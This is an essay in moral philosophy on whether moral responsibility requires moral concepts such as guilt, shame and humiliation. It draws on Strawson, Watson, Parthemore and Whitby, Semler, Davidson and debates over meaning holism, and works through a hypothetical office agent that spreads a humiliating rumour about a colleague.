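# Whether moral responsibility requires moral concepts such as guilt, shame, justice and mental anguish

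## What it means to be responsible and to have a concept

An agent is morally responsible if others can fittingly praise or blame it for what it does. For a long time, philosophers treated moral responsibility mainly as part of the problem of free will, asking whether anyone can deserve blame if earlier causes settle everything that happens. A separate debate concerns what a responsible agent has to understand. Some philosophers require a set of connected moral concepts, precise enough to distinguish guilt (over a wrong one has done) from shame (over a defect in oneself), fairness from justice, and physical pain from mental anguish. Others think the concepts count only if the agent also feels something, and still others think an agent can earn praise or blame with few or no moral concepts.

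The disagreement shows up in the case of an office agent, which may or may not be human, that spreads a false story about a colleague, Vera. It tells people that a cleaner once found her drunk and half-dressed in the stairwell. The agent knows this is false, but it likes having people gather to listen. Within a week the whole office is laughing at Vera. She stops eating in the canteen, and then she stops coming in. The agent understands bodily injury. It knows that a push on the stairs would hurt her, counts that as a reason against pushing, and has never pushed anyone. But it does not understand humiliation, and because nobody touched Vera, it cannot see what she has lost. Is the agent blameworthy, and if so, is it for lying, for humiliating her, or for not caring?

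### Control and knowledge

Causing Vera's misery does not by itself make the agent responsible for it. Vehmas (2011), in *Disability and Moral Responsibility*, gives the example of a cat that breaks a treasured sculpture. The owner may be angry, but moral indignation would be out of place because a cat cannot act with reference to right and wrong. Indignation would be appropriate if an envious neighbour smashed the sculpture. Responsibility also differs from fault. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* uses "culpability" only for being in the wrong, while responsibility means only that the act is the person's own, so that others can expect her to answer for it.

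Most philosophers put two conditions on responsibility for an action, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The control condition requires that the agent had enough freedom in acting, and the epistemic condition requires that it was sufficiently aware of what it was doing. Both go back to Aristotle, who allowed force and ignorance to count against responsibility. For example, nobody blames sailors who throw the cargo overboard to save the ship in a storm. The office agent does not have this kind of excuse, because nobody forced it to talk.

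The office agent's awareness is harder to judge. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of John, who presses a wall button and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, so that she falls and breaks an arm. To be blameworthy, John plausibly has to be aware of four things: what he is doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences, and that he could have done something else. If he thinks the button is a light switch, he knows that he is pressing a button but not that he is knocking Mary over. Similarly, the office agent knows that it is lying about Vera and that it could keep quiet, but it does not know that it is humiliating her, because it has no concept of humiliation.

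Philosophers disagree about how specifically an agent must foresee the consequences of an action to be responsible for them. Some require John to have believed that an event of this kind, a broken arm, might follow, while others require only that he believed somebody might get hurt. The office agent does not meet the stricter standard, because it did not foresee Vera's humiliation and could not have. Whether it meets the looser one depends largely on what it had noticed before. If it had seen that people who become the subject of such stories tend to sleep badly and resign, it could have expected some harm without understanding what the harm was.

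A parallel dispute concerns moral significance. One view requires the agent to believe that the act is wrong. The other requires only awareness of the features that in fact make it wrong, whether or not the agent sees them as mattering morally, so it does not require moral knowledge. An agent with few moral concepts can meet this second requirement as far as the lie goes, because the agent knows the story is false, and its falsehood is one of the things that make telling it wrong. But telling the story is also wrong because it humiliates, and the agent cannot be aware of that feature without at least a rough concept of humiliation.

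Ignorance does not always excuse. If John threw away the booklet that explained the button, his ignorance is his own fault, and most philosophers would still blame him. A missing concept is harder to trace to an earlier lapse like this. If colleagues once tried to explain to the agent why people mind ridicule, and it walked off, that would be such a lapse, but without some such history it is hard to say what the agent neglected. Aristotle would not have been persuaded by this difficulty. He held that ignorance of fact excuses (Oedipus did not know that the old man he killed was his father), but that ignorance of basic moral truths excuses no adult, because vicious people could once have chosen not to become vicious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this reason unconvincing, because Aristotle also held that upbringing forms character before children can deliberate well. The office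 agent's ignorance is also of both kinds. Vera's suffering is a fact, and that it counts against telling the story is a moral truth, and an agent with no idea of humiliation misses both.

### Attributability, accountability and resentment

If the agent does fail the epistemic condition where humiliation is concerned, it might still be responsible in some weaker or different sense. The philosopher Gary Watson distinguished two senses of responsibility in 1996, which Levy summarizes in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*. An action is attributable to someone if it expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value. She is accountable for it if others can fairly sanction her for it.

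Watson was answering Susan Wolf, whose best-known example is JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator. JoJo becomes a tyrant like his father, tortures his subjects, and is wholly content with who he is. Wolf thinks it may be unfair to hold him responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to see that what he does is wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, Watson agreed that blame raises a question of fairness when it involves demands and sanctions. But he denied that attributing the cruelty to JoJo is a superficial judgment, because the cruelty shows what JoJo fundamentally values.

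The rumour is also attributable to the office agent, at least in part, and it shows that the agent cares more about having an audience than about telling the truth. It is less clear that the rumour shows cruelty, because cruelty seems to require some idea of what the victim is going through. Whether Vera may hold the agent to account is a separate question.

Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, rejects the division and defends a single account of responsibility against David Shoemaker, who had split it into three, adding answerability for one's judgments. On Shoemaker's scheme, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Responsibility from the Margins* describes it, an agent may be responsible in one sense but not another, and so be open to some responses but not others. Vehmas, drawing on Shoemaker, ties the grasp of moral concepts to attributability, and the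 capacity to engage emotionally with others to accountability. He concedes that the fit is slightly odd, since a person without empathy can still act in ways that express what he stands for. If attributability is enough for blame, as Smith and other "attributionists" hold, Vera can blame the office agent for whatever the rumour reveals about its values. Its blindness to humiliation would then shield it from blame only to the extent that the blindness changes what the rumour reveals.

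Much of the thinking about accountability descends from *Freedom and Resentment*, a 1962 paper by the British philosopher P. F. Strawson. It starts from how much people mind about one another's attitudes. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, Strawson writes, the pain may be as sharp as if he had done it out of contempt, but only the contempt arouses real resentment. He calls resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings reactive attitudes. They are responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that an action displays, which later writers call "quality of will", and they involve a demand for a certain regard. Strawson adds that the injury in much behaviour, such as insults and deliberate rudeness, lies mainly or entirely in the attitude itself. Vera's injury is partly of this sort, because the agent has treated her as material for an anecdote.

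Two kinds of plea can soften resentment. Someone who says "He didn't know" or "he was pushed" suggests only that this injury showed no ill will, and still regards the agent as an ordinary member of the moral community. Watson later named such pleas excuses. Someone who says "He's only a child" invites others to stop resenting the agent altogether and take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, which means treating the agent as a case "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". Strawson puts pleas that the agent is deranged or morally undeveloped in the same group, and Watson calls pleas of this kind exemptions.

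Philosophers in Strawson's line give several reasons why a lack of moral understanding should exempt someone from blame, and they differ in how far they would exempt the office agent. Watson's early answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, is that blame is a form of address, and there is no point in addressing a moral demand to someone who cannot comprehend it. R. Jay Wallace argues that it is unreasonable to expect an agent to comply with a norm it cannot grasp, and so unfair to make it suffer for failing. Levy and Shoemaker argue that an agent that cannot comprehend a norm cannot flout it either, and so has not shown the disrespect that blame responds to. On Watson's reasoning, blaming the office agent might regain its point if the agent could learn from the reproach what humiliation is, but on Levy and Shoemaker's, learning this later would not turn what it did to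 Vera into disrespect.

All of these writers have difficulty with an agent whose understanding is patchy. It meant to tell the story, so it cannot claim that it did so by accident. It is also not simply a child or a madman, because nobody would hesitate to resent it if it pushed Vera down the stairs. Strawson admits that he uses "crude dichotomies", and this agent does not fit neatly on either side of them.

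### Moral agents and what they grasp

Philosophers use the phrase "moral agent" in different ways, so it does not settle the matter. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler 2025) collects several uses. Vinit Haksar means those whom we expect to meet the demands of morality, and who are subject to obligations, praise and blame. Watson means those who can act competently in moral matters. Nomy Arpaly has a theory of when actions deserve praise or blame but never defines moral agency. An agent can fit one of these uses without fitting another. The office agent, for example, is competent about bruises but not about ridicule, yet it may still have an obligation not to ridicule people. Semler's own definition is the most useful here. She defines a moral agent, roughly, as one that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for its actions. She adds that such an agent must possess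 moral concepts, which is why toddlers do not qualify, although they certainly act.

On one view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), a concept is an ability. Having the concept CAT means being able to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. Most cognitive scientists instead identify concepts with mental representations, and some philosophers identify them with the abstract meanings of words. The choice among these views matters less for questions about responsibility than one might expect, because on any of them the evidence that an agent has a concept comes from what the agent can do.

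Applying a concept correctly is only weak evidence that an agent has it. An agent that classed every story about nakedness as humiliating would often be right, but it would only be detecting something that often accompanies humiliation. It should also be able to reason with the concept. For example, if Vera is humiliated, it should be able to infer that she will probably dread the canteen, that she would have minded more if her mother had been in the room, and that a private apology will not put things right.

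An agent that has a concept should also be able to recombine it with others. The philosopher Gareth Evans called this the generality constraint. Anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G and that b is F. In Semler's example, someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. In the office, an agent that can think "Vera is humiliated" and "the manager is bruised" should also be able to think "the manager is humiliated." If it can apply the idea only to Vera, it has learned something about her but does not yet have the concept of humiliation.

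According to Christopher Peacocke, two concepts differ if swapping one for the other can turn an uninformative thought into an informative one. "Whoever feels shame feels shame" is uninformative, but replacing the second "shame" with "guilt" would make it informative. So guilt and shame are different concepts, though it hardly follows that a responsible agent needs both. An agent might get by with a coarser concept, such as "feeling bad about oneself". The office agent might have got by with "hurt feelings", but it lacked even that concept.

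Having the concept is different from having the word. People often form a new idea first and find a label for it later. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf argued that the Hopi of North America did not think about time as Europeans do, because they did not talk about it in the same way. The argument was circular, and it was also wrong about the Hopi, who speak of yesterday and tomorrow and keep time with calendar strings and sundials. Some philosophers, including Donald Davidson, hold that a creature without language has no concepts at all, but that claim is about language in general and gives no reason to expect one word for each concept. An agent can also have a word without the concept. The office agent, for example, may have picked up "humiliating" from conversation and sometimes use it correctly.

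Semler argues that having the concept of a feeling is also distinct from having the feeling. A person who has never touched sandpaper can know that it is rough. Pain is a harder example because there is something it is like to be in pain (philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness). Semler replies that an agent that had never felt pain could still know that those in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. She thinks this is enough to know one's obligations. Rodogno, whom she criticises, thinks that using the concept of moral wrongness correctly requires mastery of certain emotions. The office agent has a more basic problem than the one they disagree about, because it neither feels humiliation nor knows about it from the outside.

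### The argument from missing concepts

The pieces combine into an argument that recurs throughout this debate. IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, published a commentary on work by Marion Godman and Anneli Jefferson that finds the pattern behind arguments about psychopathy, a condition marked by callousness and a lack of empathy. Slightly generalised, it runs:

(1) An agent is blameworthy only if it grasps the moral concepts C1 to Cn.

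(2) This agent lacks some of those concepts.

(3) So this agent is not blameworthy.

The argument is valid if "grasp" means the same thing throughout, but its meaning may shift. Premise (1) is easiest to accept if grasping a concept means being able to use it tolerably well, while premise (2) is easiest to establish if it means something more, such as being moved by the concept. If the argument relies on a different sense in each premise, it fails, however good its evidence.

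Premise (1) can also mean quite different things. It may state a condition on being responsible at all, much as Parthemore and Whitby's conditions concern whether something is a moral agent at all. On this reading, if humiliation is one of the required concepts, the office agent isn't responsible for anything, including the lie, and wouldn't be responsible for pushing someone on the stairs either. That is hard to believe of an agent that understands injury as well as anyone. A defender can reply that nobody really understands injury without understanding humiliation, so such an agent is impossible. This is a serious reply, but it needs an argument that an agent can't have some moral concepts without having the others.

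On a narrower reading, an agent needs each concept only to be responsible for one kind of wrong. Levy, for example, takes psychopaths to be bad at imagining their own past and future, and argues that they therefore cannot understand the special harm of injuring a person, a being with a continuing life. IEET points out that, on his view, they can still be blamed for the lesser harm they do understand, hurting a creature that can feel. On this reading, the office agent is to blame for lying about Vera and for any ordinary harm it foresaw, but not for humiliating her. That may not satisfy Vera, who minds the humiliation far more than the lie.

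Or the premise may be a matter of degree. Vehmas holds that responsibility comes in degrees, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it implausible that all adults have the capacities for controlling action to the same extent. Someone with a vague idea of humiliation, who knows that people dislike ridicule but thinks they are just being fussy, would then deserve some blame for the rumour, more than an agent with no idea of humiliation and less than a colleague who knew exactly what the story would do. On this reading, (3) no longer follows as it stands. At most, (1) and (2) support the conclusion that the agent is less blameworthy than it would otherwise have been, to a degree that depends on how far its grasp falls short.

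## The view that responsibility requires a network of moral concepts

Defenders of what may be called the concept-network view hold that an agent is morally responsible only if it has a set of connected moral concepts, because blame makes sense only if its target could in principle answer it. They generalise from exchanges like the following. Suppose Vera tells the agent that it wronged her when it spread a story about her. To answer her, the agent has to understand that she is complaining about something it did, and that "it wasn't me" and "I didn't mean it" are different replies. It should also be able to see that it would have the same complaint if she had spread such a story about it. The agent can't answer her if it has no idea of wrongdoing, of an excuse, or of itself as the one who acted.

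### Five conditions

Parthemore and Whitby give the most detailed list of requirements in *Moral agency, moral responsibility, and artefacts* (2012). They were asking whether a machine could be a moral agent, but in *When is any agent a moral agent?* (2013) they call that question misleading, because one first has to know what any agent would need to be one. They define a moral agent as one that others can appropriately hold responsible for its actions and their consequences. It must do the right thing for the right reasons and by the right means.

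They set five conditions for moral agency. A moral agent must live in a culture with moral practices and have a body suited to acting there. It must be alive, in the sense that it keeps producing its own parts and boundary, but it need not be biological. It must have sophisticated concepts. It must be aware of itself. It must also be able to show its moral agency to others through signs, which can be gestures or pictures if it has no language. The conditions build on one another, and the 2014 version of the paper, *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artifacts*, keeps all five.

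Parthemore and Whitby consider these conditions necessary but not sufficient. They also deny that the conditions are true by definition. On their view, someone can claim that a lifeless thing is a moral agent, but has to explain why. It is therefore possible to accept some of the conditions without the others. For example, the requirement of life draws on the linguist Jordan Zlatev's claim that only living systems have values of their own, and so things have meaning only for them. Someone could reject that claim and still think that responsibility requires moral concepts. The concept-network view depends mainly on the conditions about concepts and self-awareness.

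Under these two conditions, a moral agent needs three concepts in particular. One is a concept of morality that works both as a general category and as a guide to what to do in a particular situation. An office agent that could recite "treat people with respect", but couldn't tell whether a particular story about a colleague was respectful, would have only the general category. It would have only the guide if it had memorised forty things not to do at work without knowing what they had in common.

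Parthemore and Whitby think the agent also needs an explicit concept of itself as a being that thinks and intends. They believe that any creature with concepts has at least an implicit sense of self, but that this is not enough for responsibility. An agent cannot hold itself responsible if it has no idea that it, and not someone else, acted.

The third requirement, which they expect to be the most controversial, is an implicit concept of a concept. They admit that many people have only a vague idea of what a concept is, but they require only that an agent can turn its attention from the things it thinks about to the thoughts themselves, and ask whether those thoughts are right. A colleague who catches herself enjoying the story about Vera, and thinks that this is mean of her, meets this requirement.

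### What the agent must be able to infer

Parthemore and Whitby also expect a moral agent, at least in practice, to infer from the wrongness of one kind of act whether narrower kinds are wrong. If lying is wrong, then so is lying on a tax return, and so is lying on this year's tax return. Inferences from narrower to broader kinds are much weaker. For example, it is wrong to lie about Vera, but that doesn't make it wrong to talk about her. Even when reasoning from the general to the particular, the agent has to know that some rules have exceptions, such as lying to keep a surprise party secret.

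The agent must also be able to reverse the roles, inferring "my doing x to y is wrong" from "y's doing x to me is wrong". Suppose the agent thinks that Vera's taking its umbrella is wrong. By the generality constraint, it can also think that its taking Vera's umbrella is wrong, since the second thought only swaps the two of them. But being able to think this doesn't give the agent a reason to believe it. The inference needs a further premise, which Parthemore and Whitby leave unstated, that no difference between the agent and Vera affects whether taking the other's umbrella is wrong.

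This premise is usually true for umbrellas, but it is often false elsewhere. A dentist may drill my teeth and a judge may fine me, but I may not do the same to them. An agent that reversed every judgment would therefore make many moral mistakes. To know when reversal is safe, it needs some grasp of consent, authority and competence. This is good evidence for the concept-network view, because an inference that looks as simple as any in morality depends on several other concepts.

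The agent must also be able to generalise from particular wrong acts to a broader kind of wrong act that includes them all. For instance, if it knows that it is wrong to read Vera's diary, open her post or listen at her door, it should be able to conclude that it is wrong to invade her privacy. Those acts are also all quiet and all done to Vera, but the agent must not conclude that quiet acts are wrong. It cannot learn from the examples alone which similarity matters, so it must already have some sense of what is morally relevant.

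The office agent has trouble applying the reversal to ridicule, because it has never minded being laughed at and so has no complaint of its own to reverse. Generalising might work better. If the agent noticed that nicknames, imitations and rumours all make people withdraw, it could group them as one kind of harm, which would be a first rough concept of humiliation.

An agent might make all these inferences without being able to state them, so Parthemore and Whitby look for evidence in its actions. It should move between general principles and particular cases, adapt its behaviour to new situations, and show surprise or frustration when others violate its moral expectations. They propose to map an agent's moral concepts in detail instead of giving it a pass-or-fail test.

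### Why the concepts might come as a set

Anyone who has the concept of guilt must have several others, and it is hard to say where the list ends. Guilt is about a wrong that one did oneself, so it presupposes concepts of wrongdoing, self and responsibility. Responsibility presupposes a distinction between what someone does and what happens to her, and wrongdoing presupposes a standard that an action can fail to meet.

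But most of these dependences run in one direction, and the concepts come as a set only if the dependence is mutual. It is much less clear that the concept of wrongdoing presupposes the concept of guilt. A person could know that theft is wrong, demand her bicycle back and accept "I thought it was mine" as an excuse, without any idea that thieves sometimes feel guilty afterwards. A one-way dependence would show that everyone who understands guilt understands wrongdoing, but not that every responsible agent understands guilt.

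The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave a reason to think that having a concept often requires having related beliefs. In *Rational Animals*, he discusses a dog that chases a cat and ends up barking at an oak tree. It is natural to say that the dog believes the cat went up the tree. But as the website Notes from the Wired summarises the argument, to believe that it is a tree, the dog would need some general knowledge about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, and can burn. Without any such beliefs, there is no reason to say that the dog's belief is about a tree rather than, say, a tall thing that cats disappear into.

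The same argument applies to morality. An agent might call pushing people "wrong" without treating this as a reason not to push them, expecting them to complain, or changing how it uses the word after learning that the push was an accident. Its word might as well mean "unpopular" or "against a posted rule". In this case the dependence runs both ways. A thought is about wrongdoing partly because of its connections with thoughts about reasons, complaints, excuses and amends, and those thoughts are what they are partly because of their connections with wrongdoing. A complaint unconnected to any wrong, for example, would only express displeasure.

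This is probably the best argument for the concept-network view, but it supports less than some of the view's defenders want. Davidson says there is no fixed list of beliefs one must hold to have the concept of a tree. Someone who had never heard that trees burn could still think about trees. Likewise, an agent needs many connected moral concepts to have any, but the argument does not show that the agent needs any particular one, such as shame or justice.

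Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, draws on studies of human and animal cognition to argue against Davidson's more drastic view, that creatures without language have no beliefs at all. Glock, in *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, thinks the holistic argument helps show how far thought requires language, but defends an intermediate position on which animals can have simple thoughts. If Roskies and Glock are right, a simple thought needs only a modest background. The same could be true of simple moral thoughts, so someone who holds that responsibility requires a network of moral concepts would have to accept that the network might be small.

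### How much understanding is enough

Semler excludes toddlers because they lack moral concepts, but still requires much less than Parthemore and Whitby do. For Semler, a moral agent needs some sense of what belongs to morality, and plausibly must be able to tell moral norms from merely conventional ones, but does not need a complete picture of morality or a correct moral theory. The obvious candidates for required concepts are moral wrongness and concepts used in moral reasoning, such as pain or equality.

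List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, reaches a similar view through an account of free will. According to List, an agent has free will if it acts on beliefs and goals, has alternatives to choose from, and controls what it does through its own mental states. He finds it plausible that great apes meet all three conditions. But he thinks moral responsibility also requires moral agency, which includes a capacity for moral cognition that non-human animals largely lack. The office agent clearly has free will in List's sense, since it could have kept quiet but told the story because it wanted an audience.

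The examples of toddlers and apes support the view that responsibility requires some moral concepts, but they do not show that it requires a large network of them. Toddlers also have little self-control and little idea of what will happen next week, so we cannot tell from their case how much of the exemption is due to missing moral concepts. List does not say how much moral cognition is enough, and he doesn't need to for his purposes, because he only wants to separate the ability to choose from the capacity to bear moral responsibility.

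Semler quotes Wendell Wallach and Shannon Vallor's requirement that a moral agent understand "in a holistic, integrated, and richly embodied sense, the fabric of moral life". She doubts that most human beings meet it, since people rely on intuition and find their own moral judgments confusing, and even philosophers struggle to work out fully coherent ethical views. But she agrees with Wallach and Vallor that moral understanding involves seeing how reasons and actions are connected.

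The philosopher Alison Hills has a more exact account of what this involves. Understanding why something is so, in her view, takes six abilities. Suppose that telling the story was wrong because it humiliated Vera. Someone who understands why it was wrong can:

1. follow another person's explanation of why telling the story was wrong;
2. explain this in her own words;
3. conclude, from the fact that the story humiliated Vera, that telling it was wrong, or probably wrong;
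4. draw a similar conclusion in a similar case, for example that it is wrong to use a nickname that humiliates the new trainee;
5. give the right explanation when told that telling the story was wrong;
6. give the right explanation when told that using the nickname is wrong.

An agent that had memorised the answer about Vera could give it when asked, but would not know what to say about the trainee. Semler makes the related point that a person who follows a moral rulebook might recognise moral reasons, give each its weight and act accordingly, without understanding any of it.

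Hills's abilities concern one moral fact at a time. An agent could have all six for the wrongness of pushing people and none for the wrongness of ridiculing them. The office agent is roughly like this, and so are many adults. A landlord may be able to explain well why it would be wrong to steal from his tenants, but have no idea why they hate it when he lets himself into their flats. If understanding is this patchy, Wallach and Vallor are wrong to describe it as a single fabric, and it seems more reasonable to ask what an agent understands about the particular wrong it has done.

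### Which concepts, and who would pass

One way to find out which concepts matter most is to remove them one at a time. An agent without the concept of shame could still understand that it had wronged Vera, that it owed her an apology, and that "I was pushed" would not be a good excuse for telling a story. But an agent without the concept of wrongdoing could not apologise, because it could only say that what happened was a pity. Without a concept of itself, it could regret that a rumour had spread but could not confess to starting it. If it could not distinguish doing something from having it happen, it would treat spilled coffee and thrown coffee alike.

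So responsibility seems to depend mainly on fairly basic concepts, such as wrongdoing, oneself, other people with claims of their own, action and excuse. Parthemore and Whitby likewise require an agent to have the concepts of morality, self and concept, but not to distinguish guilt from shame or fairness from justice. Adding these distinctions to the list would take a further argument, because the general fact that moral concepts are connected does not show that responsibility requires them.

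It is also hard to say how well an agent must grasp the basic concepts. The threshold cannot be full possession because, as Semler points out, nobody fully possesses any concept. Simoneau-Gilbert (2025), in *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?*, rejects thresholds for moral agency altogether. She argues that moral agency is gradual and multidimensional, and that it need not go together with moral responsibility. A defender of the concept-network view could reply that a threshold can exist even if it is vague, just as some people are certainly bald even though no exact number of hairs separates the bald from everyone else. This seems right, but it does not help someone who has to decide whether to punish an agent near the borderline.

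Any plausible threshold for moral responsibility must be low enough for ordinary adults to meet. Most of us are much more confident that our neighbours are responsible for what they do than we are of any philosophical theory about concepts, so a theory that implies hardly anyone is responsible is probably wrong. Wallach and Vallor's standard may set the threshold too high. Parthemore and Whitby's is less likely to, because it requires only an implicit concept of a concept.

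In a later abstract, *Artefactual ethics as opportunity for rethinking "natural" ethics*, Parthemore and Whitby say that artefacts should not be held to a higher standard than human beings can achieve. But they also complain that people are far too quick to excuse themselves and each other, and they want to use the high standards that people set for machines to "raise the bar for ourselves". These remarks are consistent only if someone can be a moral agent without being a good one. A manager who never examines his own thoughts may be a poor moral agent. If his thoughtlessness meant that he was not a moral agent at all, it would excuse him completely, which is contrary to what Parthemore and Whitby want.

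### If every concept depended on every other

Moral concepts may depend on one another without each depending on all the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) describes three views about whether the meanings of words depend on one another. Atomists hold that each word has its meaning independently of the others. Molecularists hold that a word's meaning depends on a small number of other words, as "kill" depends on "cause" and "die". Holists hold that the meanings of all the words in a language are interdependent, so that a change in one changes the rest. Philosophers argue about concepts in much the same terms.

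Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that strict holism leaves no two people with the same concept. Suppose all of Vera's beliefs about wrongdoing are part of her concept of it. She thinks it is wrong to break a promise to someone who has died, but her friend Tom thinks it is harmless. They therefore have different concepts of wrongdoing and, since strict holism connects all concepts, different concepts of promises and death too. Any two people disagree about something, so no two people share any concepts. Vera and Tom cannot even disagree, because when Tom says "that isn't wrong", he is not denying what Vera asserted. Nor can Tom later come to accept what he once denied, because by then he will mean something else by "wrong".

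Blame could not work if everybody had a different concept of wrongdoing. The agent could not have understood Vera when she said "you wronged me", and it could never come to admit what it had denied. The argument from missing concepts would also fail, because there would be no common concept for a responsible agent to need or for the office agent to lack.

Some holists reply that people's concepts are similar enough for practical purposes. Fodor and Lepore answer that similarity seems to consist in sharing most of one's beliefs, and on a strict holist view people do not share any. Akeel Bilgrami argues that which beliefs matter depends on context. If I offer you sugar in your coffee, we need to share only the relevant beliefs, such as that sugar is sweet. Malpas, in *Davidson's Holism*, describes a similar idea, that holism requires a principle of "localism". This works better for coffee than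 for an argument about whether the agent wronged Vera, because the people arguing disagree about exactly the beliefs that matter.

Robert Brandom suggests that the meaning of a word depends on the inferences people should make with it, which vary much less than the inferences they do make. On this account, Vera and the office agent can mean the same thing by "wrong", even though the agent misses half of what follows from calling something wrong. But then sharing a concept is easy, and responsibility depends on how well the agent can use it.

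Jackman (1999), in *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, denies that holism has the bad consequence. A student's final grade depends on all her exams, quizzes and homework, but two students with different marks can still get the same grade. Similarly, a concept could depend on all of a person's beliefs while many different sets of beliefs produced the same concept. Peter thinks elephants are afraid of mice and Mary doesn't, but both are thinking about elephants, because each person's beliefs make the most sense as beliefs about elephants. This argument is convincing for elephants but harder to apply to wrongdoing, since philosophers do not agree on what, if anything, the word refers to, and people with different moralities may disagree about central cases as well as marginal ones.

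A simpler reply is to give up strict holism and say that a small connected core is enough. Block's *Holism, Mental and Semantic* explains that molecularists tie the content of a thought to relatively small parts of the web of beliefs, which people with different theories can share. Vera and Tom disagree about promises to the dead, but they both think that there is a reason not to do what is wrong, that the victim of a wrong may complain, and that an accident can be an excuse. The standard objection, dating back to W. V. Quine, is that there is no principled way to say which beliefs belong to the core. If there isn't, molecularism leads back to holism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, many philosophers have become more optimistic about drawing the line, but whether it can be drawn remains controversial.

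The concept-network view needs an account of what an agent must understand to answer for its actions. This may not require settling what fixes the meaning of the word "wrong". We can find out what an agent must understand by looking at what people do when they complain, make excuses and apologise. But a core set of concepts chosen in this way will be small, which is a problem for the view's more ambitious defenders. It will include wrongdoing and excuses, but there is no obvious reason why it should include both guilt and shame.

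### The rumour again

The office agent lacks the concept of humiliation. How this affects its responsibility depends on which of the three readings of the argument from missing concepts is correct. On the strictest reading, the agent might not be responsible even for the lie. This reading needs an argument that nobody can understand injury without understanding humiliation, and the fact that concepts are connected does not show that. If a concept has no fixed list of connections, as Davidson says about the concept of a tree, then an agent can lack one of the connections and still have the concept.

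Suppose the agent knows that Vera could complain if it pushed her, and that it could complain if she pushed it. It also knows that tripping would be an excuse and that it ought to help her up. It is hard to deny that this agent understands what it is to wrong someone. It has the core, so it can be responsible for things, including the lie. Suppose instead that it avoids pushing people only because injuries are on a list of things to avoid, along with leaving the lights on. Then it may have no concept of wrongdoing, in which case it would not be responsible for anything. Whether it understands humiliation makes no difference in either case.

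On the narrower reading, the agent is to blame for the lie but not for the humiliation. Vera could object, with good reason, that nobody would have cared much about a lie about the lunch menu, and that this lie was serious because of what it did to her. If we set the humiliation aside, we would blame the agent roughly as we would blame a person who told a lie she thought was harmless.

Vera may still have been wronged. In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), Semler distinguishes agents whose actions can be morally wrong from agents who can also be responsible for what they do. She applies the distinction to kinds of agent, but the office agent suggests that it can also apply within a single agent. The office agent can be responsible for the lie, and it can have wronged Vera by humiliating her without being responsible for the humiliation. Vera could still insist that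 it tell everyone the truth.

The narrower reading also needs a standard for how precise the agent's concept must be. If the agent must have the exact concept, a school bully can plead that he understood teasing but not torment. But if a very vague concept is enough, such as "making things worse for someone", the agent probably had it and has no excuse. A sensible compromise is to require a concept good enough to give the agent a reason of roughly the right weight to keep quiet. Understanding that people in these stories end up resigning would be enough.

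When the agent first told the story, it could not have been indifferent to Vera's humiliation, because it did not know there was such a thing as humiliation. But by the end of the week her chair was empty. The agent could see this and could have asked somebody why. If it noticed the chair and kept telling the story, it was ignoring something it could understand, and Vera can blame it for not caring.

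On the last reading, blame depends on how well the agent grasps humiliation. Counting the inferences the agent can make is a poor way to measure this, because some, such as whether a private apology would be enough, have little bearing on whether to tell the story. The relevant ability at that stage is recognizing that Vera will mind, and how much.

Knowing about apologies matters later, when the agent has to put things right. Suppose that on Thursday someone explains to the agent what it did, and it follows the explanation, which is the first of the abilities Hills lists. It may then deserve little blame for humiliating Vera on Monday but a good deal of blame for leaving the story uncorrected on Friday.

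These readings can be combined. An agent would need the small core to be responsible for anything, at least a rough idea of a particular wrong to be responsible for that wrong, and a clearer idea of it to be fully to blame. If the office agent has the core, it would be to blame for the lie, for any harm it could foresee and for ignoring the empty chair. It would be to blame for humiliating Vera only if it told the story again after Thursday.

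## The view that moral concepts must be felt

If Thursday's explanation works, the office agent can now say why people dread ridicule, predict which stories will drive someone out of the canteen, and explain why a private apology to Vera would not put things right. But it has no feelings. It has never felt guilty or embarrassed, and passing Vera's empty chair does not upset it. Some philosophers think such an agent has learned a great deal about humiliation and wrongdoing but still lacks the concepts, or understands them too superficially to deserve blame.

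These philosophers disagree about what the agent must feel. Some require moral emotions such as guilt and resentment. Others require only pleasure and pain, or only affective empathy, which means feeling something in response to another person's feelings. A dog can feel pain without feeling guilt, and a very forgiving person may empathize with everybody without resenting anybody, so an argument for one requirement does not necessarily support the others.

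### Knowing when guilt is fitting

Rodogno's 2016 argument, which Semler sets out in order to reject, belongs to a tradition called neo-sentimentalism. Roughly, neo-sentimentalists hold that to call an act wrong is to say that certain emotions about it are fitting, such as guilt in the person who did it and anger in everyone else. Rodogno says that to use the concept correctly, we must "master the normative attribution of certain emotions", which takes more than predicting what people will feel. Most of the office laughed at the story about Vera, so an agent that went by what people felt would conclude that nothing much was wrong. It has to see that indignation would have been fitting even though hardly anyone was indignant.

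This does not yet require the agent to feel anything. A wedding guest who has never been jealous can still tell that the groom's jealousy is unreasonable. Rodogno uses an analogy with colour to argue that the agent must have emotions as well as judge them. He claims that the concept of red consists partly in justified visual experience of red. A blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequencies of everything she touches could sort tomatoes from limes and infer that something red all over is not green. But colours are also connected with moods such as happiness, tiredness and calm, and Rodogno thinks she cannot grasp these connections because they depend on what the colours look like. He likewise thinks that wrongness has aspects that only someone with moral emotions can grasp.

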